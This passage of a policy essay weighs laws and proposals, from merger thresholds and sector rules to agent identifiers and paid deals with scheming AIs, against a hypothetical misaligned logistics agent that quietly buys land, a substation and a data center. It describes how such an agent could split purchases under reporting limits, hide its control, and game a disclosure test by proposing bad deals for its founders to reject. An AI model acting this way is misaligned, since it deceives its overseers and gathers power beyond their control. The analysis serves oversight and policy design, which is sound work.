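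The Scottish Law Commission also found that the old rules were so technical that people broke them by accident, and that the worry about great landed estates no longer seemed valid. Dropping that worry is reasonable for families, whose heirs usually spend the money eventually. But even the old English rule wouldn't have stopped the logistics agent, because it didn't cover trusts set up by companies or limit what a company could reinvest for itself.

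A US corporation that keeps more profit than its business reasonably needs, in order to save its shareholders income tax, owes an extra 20% tax on the excess. A freight company that kept buying farms might have trouble showing that its business needed them. If an AI's companies grew by 25% a year entirely from retained profit, and the tax took a fifth of that profit, they would grow by 20%. Starting with $10 billion, the AI would then reach 1% of the world's wealth in 47 years instead of 36. But the tax applies only to companies that keep profits to save their shareholders tax, which may not be the founders' motive. The founders could also avoid it by choosing a type of company whose owners pay tax on the profits every year.

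### Permission for large deals

In the United States, a buyer must usually notify the government of a deal that would leave it holding more than $133.9 million of the seller's shares or assets, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department then have time to review the deal before it closes. The filing fee starts at $35,000, according to Thompson Hine's *FTC Announces Annual Adjustment to HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026*. That is less than 0.03% of the price of the smallest reportable deal, though legal fees add to the cost.

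The agent's $20 million substation is far below the threshold, which applies separately to purchases from each seller. The agent could therefore spend $1 billion on 50 substations from 50 owners without notifying anyone. Flannery's purchases in California averaged less than $6 million each, and most farmland is exempt at any price.

A company without members could make larger purchases without reporting them. A deal below $535.5 million is reportable only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million, according to Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases* (2026). A new company that nobody owns and that has only the money for the purchase might count as too small. Even if the agent did report a deal, officials would probably approve it, because they look for harm to competition and a freight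 company that buys a data center isn't buying a competitor.

Congress could close part of this gap with a reporting rule that counts all of one person's companies together. For example, anyone whose companies had bought a total of more than $50 million of land, power equipment and data centers within five years would have to report all of those purchases. In the undisclosed case, the founders' names would connect the agent's purchases, as a full ownership register would. Officials still wouldn't know that an AI had chosen the purchases, but they would know which company to ask about them. The rule would reveal much less in the falsified case if a different stranger posed as the owner of each company. It would also require reports from thousands of ordinary property investors.

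### Screening buyers and protecting sectors

Governments also screen foreign buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examined Flannery, can review foreign purchases of American businesses and of land near military bases. It has no authority over the logistics company because its founders are American. But if the agent moved its companies abroad to escape American rules, it might count as a foreign buyer and face this review.

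Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 covers British buyers too. They need approval to acquire more than 25% of certain companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including energy and data infrastructure, and a deal made without that approval is void. Ministers can also review purchases of land and equipment. They clear most deals quickly, so the burden is mainly delay and legal fees. This law would be most useful in the open case, because officials who knew an AI controlled the buyer could consider that fact in its own right, whereas in the undisclosed case they would see only the founders.

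Some sectors have rules that apply whoever the buyer is. American federal regulators must approve the sale of interstate transmission equipment worth more than $10 million, and many states review sales of local equipment. If one of these rules covered the substation, officials would have to consider the effect on customers before the agent could buy it.

Congress went much further with a 1935 law that forced many groups of power companies to break up, whether or not they had bought their companies lawfully. In the 1920s, financiers controlled many American power companies through long chains of other companies. Someone who owned just over half of each company in a chain of four could control the last one with about a sixteenth of its value. By 1932, eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned industry. A similar law could apply to an AI in the open and undisclosed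 cases without proof of a crime or a hidden goal. Congress repealed the 1935 law in 2005, after critics, including much of the power industry, argued that it held back investment.

An American bank generally can't buy another bank if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. This cap doesn't limit growth from new customers, so JPMorgan Chase was still able to pass 10%. It was also able to buy First Republic in 2023 because the law makes an exception for failing banks. The agent's freight company would need regulators' approval to buy an ordinary bank, and American law generally keeps banks separate from other businesses.

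Several farming states limit corporate landowners. Iowa bars most ordinary companies from buying farmland and restricts many qualifying farm companies to 1,500 acres each. An AI would need 47 of these companies to own as much land as California Forever does. It could also ask the founders to buy the land in their own names, since people face no such limit. Courts can also overturn these limits. A federal appeals court struck down Nebraska's in 2006 because it discriminated against people from other states.

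### Rules written for AI agents

Researchers and legislators have proposed rules that would apply to AIs directly. The table gives a rough assessment of five of them.

| Proposal | Where it would help most | Could an AI avoid it abroad? | Cost to ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for agents | Open case | Yes, unless other countries require them | Low |
| Duty to disclose AI control | Undisclosed case | Not when buying local land | Low, but hard to define |
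| A human answerable for each agent's assets | Open and undisclosed cases | Partly | Regular reviews |
| Cap on an agent's holdings | Open case | Yes, except for local assets | High for large firms run by AI |
| Monitoring of large computing sites | All three, if the site is large | Yes, without a treaty | High for data centers |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for agents and ways to link each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. The payment industry's know-your-agent schemes are an early version. Identifiers could spread without a law if sellers refused to deal with unidentified agents. But a farmer would probably deal with the logistics company's human lawyer, and so would have no agent identifier to check.

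A duty to disclose AI control would work better for land. California already forbids using bots to mislead customers about whether they are dealing with a human in certain online sales, but a company can let an AI choose its purchases without misleading anyone in this way. A law about control would need a test, such as requiring a company to declare that an AI controls it if no human has rejected any of the AI's proposals above $100,000 for two years. The logistics company would have to declare this today, but its agent could avoid the requirement by proposing a terrible investment every year for the founders to reject.

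A law could also raise the penalties for lying. Salib and Goldstein argue that penalties for AIs should reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because often the violation will have harmed nobody yet. Suppose hiding its control is worth $5 million to an AI, and the authorities discover one such case in ten. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the AI, more than twice the price of the substation. Penalties this severe could ruin an honest company that misunderstood the test.

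*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. If the law required disclosure, such an agent would reveal what it controlled without being threatened, even if nobody could check. But until then, it could accumulate as much as it liked without telling anyone. The proposal also depends on developers making the AI law-abiding after they have failed to give it the right goals.

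Making a human answerable for the agent's purchases might do more about the founders' neglect. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The law could similarly require a founder to sign a yearly list of everything the agent controls, with the reason for each purchase. He might sign without reading it, but he would have a reason to ask someone, or another AI, to check it. The list wouldn't prove that the agent's reasons were honest, but it would at least make the founders look at the farmland, the substation and the data center together.

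To cap an agent's holdings, regulators would have to decide what counts as one agent. If each copy of a model had its own $10 million limit, 100 copies could together hold $1 billion. If one limit covered every copy, thousands of unrelated businesses that use Claude would share it. Applying one limit to all agents with the same goal would make more sense, but regulators can't reliably identify an agent's goal. Salib and Goldstein suggest limiting what AIs may buy instead. They would consider banning AIs from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. A ban on weapons wouldn't affect the logistics agent, but a ban on political influence could keep it from lobbying against new rules on land or power.

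Large computing sites are easier to find than agents. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed an international agreement to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. That threshold would include many universities and companies. The agreement would cover the agent's data center but not a single server with eight H100s, which is enough to keep the agent running.

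Inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might have to log how they use computing power and share copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also oppose comprehensive privacy rights for AIs, since an AI could use privacy to develop new abilities in secret. But inspecting the logistics agent's records could also expose the founders' business records and its tenants' secrets.

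### Letting AIs own property openly

Many of these rules would give a misaligned AI another reason to hide. For example, an AI that controls a company would prefer to conceal this if disclosing it meant the company would lose its land. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property and make contracts, to give them a reason to remain peaceful. Courts could then also impose small fines for small offenses, whereas a fine would do little to deter an AI that expects its developer to delete it anyway.

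They accept that property could make an AI more dangerous, but only if the AI started out strong enough to threaten people, used its rights to become much stronger, and ended up with nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade. They argue that without rights such an AI would attack at once, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. They also propose strengthening human defenses, for example with an off switch, which wouldn't have to work every time to make an attack a bad gamble.

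This comparison doesn't quite fit the logistics agent, which has no rights and hasn't attacked anyone. If the law gave it property rights, it might keep buying the same land, but openly. That would be an improvement in one respect, because officials would know who owned the land and could tax it or attach conditions. But open ownership would also end the agent's dependence on the founders, who can currently dismiss it.

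### Paying AIs to cooperate

Developers could also offer a misaligned AI a deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose human trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its promise, and the AI couldn't spend it on anything harmful.

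The main difficulty is trust, because developers often test AIs in invented situations, and an AI may suspect that an offer is another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers from Redwood Research and Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, sometimes offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money had no more effect on its behavior than the chance to take its objection to Anthropic's head of model welfare. Payment could also backfire, because an AI that can sell evidence of its past scheming for $5,000 has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

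A more serious objection is that paying a misaligned AI gives it the resources people worry about. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) accepts this for an AI that values every extra dollar equally. If such an AI had an even chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to deter it from trying, and it might then be able to seize the rest.

The paper's answer is to train AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility, a measure of how much it values its situation, of

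$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI gets. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it *x* dollars. If it would otherwise end up with nothing, it prefers the payment when

$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right)>0.5$$

or when *x* is above about $393. An offer of $394 is enough, which comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income by 10% a year. An AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

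The result depends on the AI believing that people are slightly more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed. If it gave rebellion a 52% chance of success and payment a 51% chance, no offer would be enough, because the left side can never exceed 0.51. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that extremely powerful AIs might reject every offer, and expresses hope that deals with weaker ones will help people prepare.

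Risk aversion would also weaken the motive for lawful accumulation, although the paper focuses on rebellion. With $1,000, the AI in its main example already has more than 99.99% of the utility money could ever give it. Even the much less risk-averse AI gets past 99% with $5 million, a quarter of the price of the substation. Neither would have much reason to spend eight years buying land. This assumes the training works, but developers who fail to give an AI the right goals might also fail to give it the right attitude to risk. The paper expresses cautious optimism because many degrees of risk aversion would work and developers can easily tell which choices to reward.

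Small payments could still add up. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying each running copy, perhaps with tens or hundreds of times the minimum to allow for mistakes. At $10 a day each, a million copies would earn $3.65 billion a year. If the copies were less risk-averse than intended and pooled their money, they could buy far more than the logistics agent has. Developers would need to vet what the copies bought together as well as what each bought alone.

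Deals with an AI also become harder once it has property. A new model that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to lose by revealing its goals. By its eighth year, the logistics agent controls a profitable company, a substation and a data center, and it could lose all of them if it told the founders what it was doing. To persuade it to tell them, the founders would probably have to let it keep some of what it had bought.
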